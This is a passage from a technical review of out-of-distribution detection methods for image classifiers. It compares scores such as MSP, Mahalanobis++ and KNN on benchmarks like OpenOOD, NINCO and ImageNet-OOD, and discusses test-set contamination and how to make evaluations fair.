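The class averages in the example become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the OOD image moves to (0.71, 0.71). If the shared standard deviation is now 0.2, the image's distance to either class is about 14.6, and the detector flags it. KNN already includes this scaling, which Sun and colleagues had found essential. Müller and Hein seem to have been the first to apply it to the Mahalanobis distance on networks trained without it.

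The tests used 44 public ImageNet classifiers and OpenOOD's five test sets. The next table gives FPR@95, the percentage of OOD images mistaken for ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%.

| Score | Average of 44 | SwinV2-B | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7 | 43.4 | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| Maximum logit | 49.0 | 35.3 | 75.8 | 48.4 |
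| ReAct with energy | 51.0 | 30.9 | 99.4 | 42.1 |
| ASH-S | 90.7 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 40.6 |
| KNN | 48.9 | 40.0 | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 35.7 | 53.1 | 72.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 41.6 | 49.5 | 95.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 26.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Mahalanobis++ has the best average by seven points and was the best method tested on 30 of the 44 networks. It beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on all but three networks, two of which are transformers whose feature lengths needed little correction. It also passed all 17 tests with very simple images, such as plain black ones, on the three networks for which the main paper gives results. The ordinary version failed between 5 and 14 of these tests because such images produce short feature vectors.

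The two ResNet-50 columns show that changing the training recipe can reverse the ranking. The Mahalanobis distance is the best score in the table on one network. On the other it is the worst, no better than guessing, and ASH-S rises from second worst to best. The first ResNet-50 has the same 80.9% accuracy as the TorchVision 2 classifier, so it is probably the network on which ReAct also failed in Krumpl and colleagues' study.

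ASH-S beat MSP on only one of the 44 networks, probably partly because its formula divides one sum of activations by another. These activations can't be negative in a ResNet, but they can be in many newer networks, where positive and negative values may partly cancel out in the sums. Negative activations can't fully explain the result, since ASH-S also lost to MSP on several ResNets.

Mahalanobis++ is simple in that it has no settings to tune and needs only a few lines of code. But like the ordinary Mahalanobis detector, it needs statistics from the training images, which a user may not have.

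The same results allow a comparison between changing the score and changing the network. The table shows four of the networks that appear both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much larger labelled collection.

| Network | MSP, no pretraining | MSP, pretrained | Mahalanobis++, no pretraining | Mahalanobis++, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 | 41.7 | 44.6 | 24.3 |
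| ConvNeXtV2-B | 58.8 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 21.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 62.4 | 43.4 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B | 59.7 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 32.5 |

On the first three networks, pretraining lowers MSP's error by about 20 points, and so does replacing MSP with Mahalanobis++. On the two ConvNeXt networks, MSP with pretraining is slightly better than Mahalanobis++ without it. A user can combine the two improvements, and on the first three networks their gains nearly add up. On DeiT3-B, pretraining lowers MSP's error by only 4 points but Mahalanobis++'s by 14, so the benefit of a better network can also depend on the score. But some of the pretraining gain may be an artefact, because the classes of SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K and the pretrained networks have probably learned many of them.

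### Groups of tied winners

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) asked whether one can predict which scores will suit a classifier. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and on a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They trained each VGG-13 with three losses and repeated every training run five times.

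Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for groups of scores that they couldn't tell apart statistically, rather than a single winner. They first used a Friedman test to check whether the scores differ at all, and then compared every pair. The top group contains the best score and others, with no significant difference between any two members. These groups had 2.5 members on average. Because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't correct for the many comparisons they made, some scores outside a group may belong in it.

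They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space. Their "near" group is easier than OpenOOD's near-OOD group, because the listed OOD sets contain scenes, textures and house numbers. The table shows which scores appeared most often in the top groups.

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting misclassified ID images | MSP, GEN | MSP, GEN |
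| Near | energy, maximum logit | no clear pattern |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, feature residual, ViM |

CTM compares the directions of feature vectors. The reconstruction error, the feature residual and the extra logit in ViM all measure how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of the training features.

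Simple output scores did best on VGG-13 when the OOD images were closest to the training images, which is usually the harder case. They didn't dominate on the transformer. MSP was among the best on both networks at spotting the classifier's own mistakes, which agrees with Krumpl and colleagues' results.

### Predicting a good detector from the features

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these differences to neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class cluster tightly around their average, the class averages spread out at equal angles, and the last layer's weights line up with those averages. VGG-13 was close to this state, while the fine-tuned transformers were far from it. Classifiers with similar geometry tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

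They therefore took eight measurements of collapse, which require only the training images, and trained a simple statistical model on the VGG-13 results. The model uses these measurements to recommend a shortlist of scores for a new classifier. For ResNet-18 classifiers that were not used to train it, the shortlists contained about eight of the 22 scores.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier judged each shortlist by its regret, which is how much worse its best score was than the best score among all 22 detectors. The underlying error measure, AUGRC, is the risk from wrong predictions that the detector lets through, averaged over all thresholds.

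| OOD images | Always CTM | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlists of eight scores had 55% to 80% less regret than CTM, the strongest single score. Part of this reduction comes from the length of the lists, because a longer list is more likely to include a good score. Even a random list of eight easily beats CTM. Compared with random lists, the predicted shortlists cut regret by about 36% for near and mid images and 65% for far ones. These figures are based on the best score in each list, but a user would still have to choose one without knowing which is best.

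The prediction worked much less well on other kinds of networks. On 47 ImageNet classifiers, the predicted shortlists had an average regret of 1.05 and random ones 1.25, a difference that could be due to chance. On fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists did no better than random ones. With last layers trained on frozen DINOv2 and CLIP networks, the predicted shortlists had a regret of 8.08 on far images, compared with 0.85 for always using Mahalanobis++.

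That failure occurred because the statistical model can recommend only scores that did well on VGG-13, where Mahalanobis++ rarely reached the top group. It recommended Mahalanobis++ for just 32% of the DINOv2 and CLIP classifiers. Feature geometry is of limited use for choosing a score when the model's training examples come from one family of small networks.

The ImageNet tests also independently support Mahalanobis++, which was the best single score in 34% of the combinations of classifier and OOD set, compared with 6% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. But NNGuide was the safest single score over all 47 classifiers, 16 of which were ResNet-50s. It had the lowest average regret, at 4.6, compared with 7.2 for Mahalanobis++.

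## Are the benchmarks measuring the detection of new classes?

Every comparison so far has assumed that a higher AUROC means better detection of new classes, but AUROC can also reflect flaws in the test set. If all the OOD images are slightly blurrier than the ID images, a detector that responds to blur gets a perfect score without recognising new classes. And if some images labelled OOD actually show known classes, a detector that correctly accepts them gets a lower score. Researchers have found both kinds of problem in widely used test sets.

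### Resizing errors in two test sets

Testing a CIFAR classifier on photographs from other collections requires shrinking them first. Liang and colleagues, who introduced ODIN, released two shrunken sets, one of LSUN scenes and one of Tiny ImageNet photographs.

In *CSI*, which introduced the contrastive training method of that name, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found that incorrect resizing had left artefacts in both sets. A detector can pick out such images from simple pixel statistics, whatever they show. Tack and colleagues corrected the sets and tested several methods on the original and corrected versions. The table gives AUROC in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last two rows use MSP as the score.

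| Training | LSUN, original | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction, no class labels | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| CSI, no class labels | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary training | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| CSI with class labels | 96.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 |

Every figure is lower on the corrected images, but ordinary training with MSP lost the least. CSI's lead over it shrank from 5.6 to 4.6 points on LSUN and from 7.9 to 5.0 on ImageNet. The artefacts therefore flattered the more elaborate method, although most of its lead was real. (ODIN's large gain on Tiny ImageNet, described earlier, came from cropped images, so this error doesn't explain it.)

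OpenOOD 1.5 leaves out both resized sets because they make detection trivial. Zhang and colleagues charted the test sets in more than 100 recent papers and found that several still relied on unrealistic or flawed data.

### Known classes among the unknown

For ImageNet classifiers, the bigger problem is that some of the images treated as OOD show a known class. With 1,000 known classes, it is hard to find photographs that contain none of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of the common test sets and counted those that showed a known class, ignoring unclear cases.

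| Test set | Images showing a known class (%) | Role in OpenOOD's ImageNet tests |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | none |
| Species | 57.0 | near-OOD in 2022 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | near-OOD in 2023 |
| Textures | 25.6 | far-OOD in both versions |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | near-OOD in 2022 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | near-OOD in 2022, far-OOD in 2023 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | near-OOD in 2022, far-OOD in 2023 |

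Some of these images belong to categories that should not have been in the set. The largest group in Species is fungi, although ImageNet has a mushroom class. Places includes hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other images, the category is new but a known object also appears, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky or a plate in a photograph of a table knife.

Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no known object, even in the background. One of their examples shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. ImageNet has a class for oranges but not for flying foxes. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image, while a weaker ResNet-50 classified it as a squirrel monkey with low confidence and so flagged it. The usual scoring counts the ResNet as right and the transformer as wrong, which Bitterwolf and colleagues think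 unfairly penalises the better network. But someone who wants a warning about unfamiliar animals would probably want that image flagged.

Even with this reservation, a test set with so many known objects can't give a perfect detector a perfect score. Suppose a detector ranks every true OOD image above every ID image, and the mislabelled images look to it like any other ID images. It then wins only half of the comparisons that involve a mislabelled image. If a fraction c of the test set is mislabelled, its AUROC is

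(1 − c) · 1 + c · ½ = 1 − c/2

For SSB-hard, c is 0.416, so the result is about 79%. Averaging this with 100% on NINCO, the other near-OOD set, gives a ceiling of about 90% for OpenOOD's near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K. This ceiling is rough because a detector may still flag an image whose known object is small, and because OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard has 980 classes instead of the original 1,000. Still, the 84.0% that ISH reached with SCALE looks better against a ceiling of about 90% than against one of 100%.

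Contamination can also distort comparisons between detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured FPR@95, which uses a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, on a vision transformer before and after removing images of known objects. Removing them lowered MSP's FPR@95 by 25.6 points on Species and 19.6 on Places, and the Mahalanobis distance's by 33.2 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore understated the Mahalanobis distance's advantage by about seven points, which favoured the simple baseline, unlike the resizing artefacts.

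### What NINCO showed

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a clean and difficult OOD set must be checked by hand, because a program that could filter the images would already have solved the detection problem. For NINCO, they inspected every image themselves and dropped those with a partly visible known object, doubtful cases, and photographs without the new object itself, such as pictures of animal tracks.

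NINCO has 64 classes, so it can show which new objects a detector misses. The best combination tested on NINCO was the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer. It still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks tend to mistake for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they mistake for bagels. Many people would also struggle to tell the seals from sea lions, but they should be able to tell donuts from bagels.

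On the clean images, only the relative Mahalanobis distance (OpenOOD's RMDS) and scores based on the angle between feature vectors beat MSP with any consistency across a wide range of networks. On the pretrained transformer, the maximum logit had a much better average than MSP, but the gain came from the easier classes, and the two were about equal on the hard ones.

### ImageNet-OOD

NINCO's photographs come from several collections, so they may differ from ImageNet's in style as well as in class. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove the difference in style too. They took all their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also supplied the 1,000 standard classes, and narrowed it down in four steps.

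1. They removed the known classes and every broader or narrower category in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts behind ImageNet's labels. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream, which is a known class.
2. They removed all living things, because WordNet's categories for them are inconsistent. For example, it doesn't list cattle under "herbivore".
3. They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as familiar. A classifier that knows only dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", and then it is unclear whether a cat is new.
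4. They compared the remaining candidates by eye with related known classes, dropped those that people can hardly tell apart, such as violas and violins, and checked the final images for wrong labels.

The manual work took about 26 hours and left ImageNet-OOD with 31,807 images in 637 classes. The dataset is clean, but it has no animal or plant classes, whereas more than half of NINCO's classes come from the Species dataset. ImageNet-OOD therefore doesn't test detectors on the fur seals and spiders that are hardest to detect in NINCO.

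Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K, using the settings that each method's inventors had recommended. The table gives average AUROC in percent. Max-Cosine is a variant of the maximum logit, and ASH-B is another version of ASH. In the last column, the ID images come from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in forms such as drawings, toys and tattoos.

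| Score | OpenImage-O against ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

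On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, both gains disappear, and the best score, Max-Cosine, leads MSP by only 0.9 points. ASH-B and ViM lose their lead when only the OOD images change, so settings that didn't suit all 13 networks can't explain the loss, though they may explain some of the low figures for ReAct and KNN.

All the figures in the last column are below 50%, which means that every detector usually rates a drawing of a known object as more likely to be out-of-distribution than a photograph of a new one. MSP makes this mistake less often than the others.

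### Style or difficulty?

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that newer detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Among the images on which ViM and MSP disagree most, ViM tends to flag those that look like textures. ASH-B tends to flag images that contain text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both kinds than ImageNet-OOD.

A simpler possible explanation is that ImageNet-OOD is harder, and that all detectors may score similarly on a hard test. To rule this out, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared images that were equally far from the training data. They measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet-1K neighbour, using a network trained on an unrelated collection, and split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD by that distance into 100 subsets each. They computed the AUROC of each subset against ordinary ImageNet images on a ResNet-50.

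At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged the restyled known objects more readily than the new ones. For energy, a straight line fitted to the ImageNet-R subsets started almost ten points higher than the line for ImageNet-OOD. For MSP, the two lines were too close to tell apart statistically. This is fairly good evidence, though it depends on whether the other network's distances measure a change of style and a change of class in the same way.

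They also tried the scores on ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so its scores should not separate one set of images from another, and every AUROC should be near 50%. It was on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. We can learn little about trained networks from this test, but it suggests that ImageNet-OOD has about the same low-level image statistics as ImageNet-1K, as intended.

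The detector's sensitivity to style causes users to lose correct predictions. The next table shows the percentage of correctly classified images that the detector would reject if its threshold were strict enough to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images.

| Score | Ordinary ImageNet images | Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | Restyled images (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
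| Maximum logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ReAct | 27.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |

On ordinary images, MSP and the maximum logit perform almost equally well. On corrupted images, ViM discards 85% of the classifier's correct answers, and even MSP discards 54%.

The maximum logit's small gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD comes from accepting more images that the classifier gets wrong. It separates new objects from misclassified images better than MSP does, with an AUROC of 61.8% against 54.7%, but separates them from correctly classified images slightly worse, at 86.3% against 86.9%. Accepting more misclassified images is an improvement if the task is to find new classes, since those images still belong to known classes. It doesn't help catch the classifier's mistakes, and when Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky scored the detectors on that task instead,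 MSP performed best in every comparison.

### Does the finding still hold?

The claim that newer methods barely improve on MSP dates from 2023 and covers only convolutional networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader range of networks on ImageNet-OOD. The table gives FPR@95 for four of them, with the threshold again set on ID images.

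| Network | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2 | 44.8 |

The maximum logit is still no better than MSP on the first three networks, but it beats MSP by 11 points on the largest. The choice of network matters more than the choice of detector, since moving from the ResNet-50 to the large DINOv2 network lowers MSP's error by 21 points. However, the DINOv2 network was pretrained on so many images that they probably included many of the "new" objects.

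SSB-hard, which also comes from ImageNet-21K, is another test of recent methods. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) introduced a detector called OCO. It divides an image's features among six "slots", each of which should capture one object or part of the scene, and classifies every slot separately. It then checks whether the same combination of classes occurred in a training image, as a camel and a penguin probably did not.

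On a vision transformer, OCO reached an AUROC of 73.2% on SSB-hard, compared with 67.8% for both the maximum logit and SCALE. This gain of over five points on images from ImageNet's own source suggests that newer methods can get better at detecting new classes, although SSB-hard's contamination makes the comparison less clear. OCO combines a new score with an extra trained component. In Dai and colleagues' breakdown on a 200-class ImageNet subset, a change to how that component is trained accounted for about two thirds of the total AUROC gain, and the co-occurrence score added the rest.

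### Full-spectrum detection

If detectors react so strongly to style, they should do badly at full-spectrum detection, which counts altered images of known classes as ID. OpenOOD 1.5 includes a full-spectrum test for its two ImageNet benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues kept the OOD sets the same and added three kinds of images to the ID side: 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which cover 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity; the restyled images of ImageNet-R; and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

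Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10 points for most methods. MSP dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%, and the template-based score SHE dropped from 73.8% to 61.2%. The training method MOS dropped least, from 72.9% to 66.2%, and Zhang and colleagues suggest it as a baseline for later work on this task.

These results only partly agree with those of Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, who found MSP the least sensitive to style. In OpenOOD, MSP lost 15 points, SHE lost 13 and GradNorm only 10. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because *ImageNet-OOD* doesn't report how SHE or GradNorm handle altered images. But the OpenOOD results show that not all newer scores are more sensitive than MSP.

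Augmentation can help more here than in the standard setting. A classifier trained on distorted images learns to give a distorted image of a dog the same label as a normal one, so the features and logits of the two should become more alike. This should make the detector less likely to flag the distorted image. Standard detection doesn't include distorted images of known classes that the detector must accept, so augmentation can help only indirectly there.

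The next table gives AUROC on ImageNet-1K in the full-spectrum setting, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second. Accuracy is measured on all ID images, including the altered ones.

| Training | MSP | SHE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.79 / 72.32 | 61.21 / 83.04 | 54.35 |
| StyleAugment | 62.09 / 74.37 | 66.64 / 82.64 | 55.44 |
| RandAugment | 61.36 / 72.07 | 64.41 / 76.68 | 55.57 |
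| AugMix | 63.14 / 74.62 | 69.66 / 83.06 | 57.46 |
| DeepAugment | 63.51 / 75.40 | 68.27 / 78.85 | 57.82 |
| PixMix | 62.51 / 73.47 | 65.02 / 77.03 | 57.27 |
| RegMixup | 61.32 / 72.87 | 64.71 / 81.23 | 55.55 |

All six augmentations improve near-OOD detection with both scores. Even StyleAugment, which did little or nothing for near-OOD detection on ImageNet-1K in the standard setting, improves it by 5.4 points with SHE. This result fits the explanation, since StyleAugment trains the classifier on the kind of change that ImageNet-R contains.

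AugMix with SHE gives the best near-OOD result, 69.66%, which is 8.87 points above MSP on an ordinary classifier. AugMix alone adds 2.35 points to MSP and SHE alone adds 0.42, so the other 6.10 points appear only when the two are combined. This interaction is much stronger than the one between AugMix and ASH in standard detection. In both cases, AugMix's classifier had twice the usual training time, which may have contributed.

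Data augmentation doesn't clearly improve far-OOD detection. With SHE, AugMix barely changes it (83.06% against 83.04%), and the other five augmentations lower it, RandAugment and PixMix by about six points each. With GradNorm, all six lower it. Zhang and colleagues do not determine why. Training a classifier to recognize a dog in heavily distorted images may also make it more likely to classify a close-up of woven cloth as a dog.

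More recent detectors have the same weakness. Dai and colleagues ran the full-spectrum test on a vision transformer and averaged AUROC over five OOD sets. The maximum logit fell from 82.5% in the standard setting to 68.2%, SCALE from 82.8% to 67.8%, and OCO from 86.0% to 73.2%. On SSB-hard, the maximum logit scored 52.3%, so it barely separated new classes from a mixture of normal and altered images of known ones.

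How far these low scores should count against the detectors is debatable. The ordinary classifier labels only 54% of the full-spectrum ID images correctly, so nearly half the images a detector is supposed to accept will be mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues' objection to flagging a blurred dog is a good reason to accept the images that the classifier still labels correctly. For the rest, a warning seems more useful than a wrong label, but full-spectrum AUROC penalises detectors for giving one.

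### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues go beyond criticising the test images and argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier can't be expected to find new classes, whichever score they use. Logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and feature-based scores measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the image comes from outside the known classes.

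The simplest demonstration uses a ResNet-18 trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. The network was about 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, little better than guessing. Training had not rewarded the network for learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so no score could recover that information from the features.

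To see how much this matters on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ID features from OOD features using labelled examples of both, which a real detector does not have. They treat the oracle's errors as ones that no feature-based method can avoid. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error was still more than 5% for the largest DINOv2 network.

Their word for this error, "irreducible", is too strong, because a nonlinear method might separate images that the oracle can't. An error of this size also implies that the large network's features do contain most of the necessary information.

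Knowing which features to use is the harder problem. Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the main directions in feature space that worked best for a given OOD set. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four networks. But on one vision transformer, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other sets, such as Textures and iNaturalist. A user who doesn't know what the new objects will be can't choose directions this way.

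A classifier can be uncertain about images of known classes and confident about images labelled as new. Many ImageNet photographs show several known objects, so the classifier is unsure which one to name. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The same scores did no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, because the classifier was as confident about those images as about ordinary ones. This second example is weaker evidence, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that the "striped" images often show zebras, which are a known class, so some of that confidence was justified.

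The usual remedies have drawbacks or limits. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, Outlier Exposure improved detection on most OOD sets but cut accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%. This loss is hardly visible on OpenOOD's ordinary test images, where Outlier Exposure lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Li and colleagues also tried adding an "unknown" class. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

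The best reply is that a score can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing. The cat and dog example depends on the network having only three classes to learn. With a thousand classes, including many kinds of dog, a network has to learn far more features, and some of them will also distinguish new objects. Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, and their figures for the large DINOv2 network show by how much.

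Their preferred goal also runs into the difficulty they describe. They want methods that estimate the probability that an image x is OOD. By Bayes' rule, this is

P(OOD | x) = P(OOD) · p(x | OOD) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of all the images that the system receives. The term p(x | OOD) describes what the unknown images look like, and nobody knows that in advance. Li and colleagues themselves note that what counts as OOD depends on the user. Any detector therefore has to rely on a substitute for this probability, and the practical question is how well the substitute works on the images a particular user is likely to meet.

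Their result about feature directions is harder to dismiss, and it helps explain why no single detector was best across OpenOOD. If the features that reveal one kind of new object make another kind harder to detect, even a perfectly clean test set can rank detectors only for the kind of new object it contains.

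## What does a fair comparison of detectors require?

Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of test sets, so two papers that both report results for CIFAR-10 may have tested on entirely different OOD images. This inconsistency continued after the first version of OpenOOD came out. Some researchers had also trained or tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they later used for testing.

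### Tuning on the test images

A fair comparison requires the same test sets for every detector, and no detector should be tuned on the test images, because that makes its score too high. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) measured this effect in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They trained an ordinary two-way classifier to tell the images of one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, from those of one outlier dataset, and it was almost always right. They then replaced the outliers with images from a third dataset that the classifier had never seen. Its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing gives 50%, because it had learned to recognise only one kind of outlier.

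Shafaei and colleagues propose tuning every detector on one outlier dataset, testing it on another, and averaging the results over all combinations, 308 per method in their study. The methods with the most freedom to adapt were generally the most overrated in the usual tests. This procedure is also stricter than AUROC because it fixes the threshold during tuning and then applies it to new outliers.

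Even one adjustable number can make a comparison unfair. Liang and colleagues tuned ε, the size of ODIN's change to each test image, separately for each OOD set. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports that there is no principled way to set ε without OOD images. The best value depends on the OOD set and even on the amount of training data, and an arbitrary value can make ODIN perform worse than MSP. For a fairer comparison, *Generalized ODIN* tested its method against versions of ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance that need no OOD images for tuning.

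The outliers used to tune a detector should belong to different classes from those used to test it, as they do in OpenOOD 1.5, and preferably come from a different source. Using different photographs from the same outlier dataset for tuning and testing isn't enough. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) calls this practice common but overly optimistic, because it assumes that all outliers resemble each other.

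### Equal tuning budgets

The choice of tuning images can change the ranking of detectors even when none of those images appear in the test. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned five detectors in three ways, none of which used real OOD images. The first used random noise images, and the second used training-set photographs with small changes computed to mislead the classifier. The third, their own method, leaves out some known classes, trains a classifier on the rest, and treats the missing classes as OOD. They repeat this with many random choices of classes, which requires training dozens of extra networks, and apply the resulting settings to the full classifier.

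KNN, ReAct and ASH each have one setting. Two other methods that reshape activations, VRA and PLF, have three and seven settings respectively. The table gives AUROC in percent for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100 images.

| Detector | Settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on misleading images | Tuned on left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| ReAct | 1 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
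| ASH | 1 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| VRA | 3 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| PLF | 7 | 82.5 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

VRA is the worst of the five detectors after tuning on noise but almost ties with ReAct for second place after tuning on left-out classes. KNN doesn't change at all in this comparison. But with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, its AUROC on iNaturalist was 63.8% after tuning on noise and 86.4% after tuning on misleading images, so even a detector with few settings can be very sensitive to them.

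Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with OpenOOD's tuning, which uses real OOD validation images. They describe the results as generally comparable, but on ImageNet-1K far-OOD images, tuning without the validation images hurt the more flexible detectors much more. AUROC fell by 3.4 points for PLF and 3.0 for VRA, compared with 1.0 for ReAct, 0.5 for ASH and about 0.3 for KNN. As a result, ReAct rose from fourth place to second. Because the validation images share a source with one of the three far-OOD test sets, the benchmark probably overstates how well detectors with many settings perform.

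An equal tuning budget means the same validation images and the same number of trials for every detector. Allowing five values per setting isn't equal, because it gives KNN 5 combinations to try, VRA 125 and PLF 78,125. The simple baseline should be tuned too, so a detector like ReAct is more fairly compared with temperature scaling, which has one setting, than with MSP, which has none.

### The same classifier for every detector

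When Yang and colleagues compared PixMix with KNN in 2022, both the classifier and the score differed, so we can't tell from the result how much PixMix's training contributed.

A fair comparison requires training a classifier with each augmentation and running every score on each classifier, as in the two-by-two comparison of AugMix and ASH. Methods that change the loss, such as LogitNorm, also need to be tested with each augmentation, so a claim that PixMix beats LogitNorm should include results for LogitNorm trained on PixMix images. All the classifiers should train for the same number of epochs. The comparison should also cover more than one training recipe, because Krumpl and colleagues found that rankings changed considerably among their 56 versions of ResNet-50.

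A carelessly implemented baseline can also make a comparison unfair. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found such a problem in the usual way of calculating MSP. Standard 32-bit numbers can't distinguish values extremely close to 1 from 1 itself. With ten classes, if the highest logit exceeds all the others by 20 or more, its probability rounds to exactly 1. All such images get the same MSP, so the detector can't rank them.

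With 32-bit numbers, the softmax rounded the top probability to exactly 1 for 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images on a vision transformer. When Jaeger and colleagues used MSP to separate the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes, AUROC was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. On convolutional networks, 32-bit numbers did almost no harm. The maximum logit doesn't go through the softmax, so on a transformer it could appear to beat MSP by several points because of rounding alone. Switching to 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax easily fixes the problem.

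### Was PixMix's lead in 2022 real?

PixMix led LogitNorm by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 near-OOD images, but each method had only one training run. A second run would start from different random weights and give a slightly different result, so the lead may be no larger than the usual variation between runs.

For the same test in version 1.5, KNN's standard deviation was 0.20 points, between LogitNorm's 0.08 and MSP's 0.25. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for PixMix. Assume that the standard deviation is 0.3 for both PixMix and LogitNorm, and that their runs are independent. The standard deviation of the difference between one run of each is then

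√(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42

The lead of 0.6 points is only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of at least 0.6 in either direction would occur in about 16% of such comparisons. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −0.2 to 1.4 points. PixMix may well be better than LogitNorm on this test, but the 2022 result doesn't establish it.

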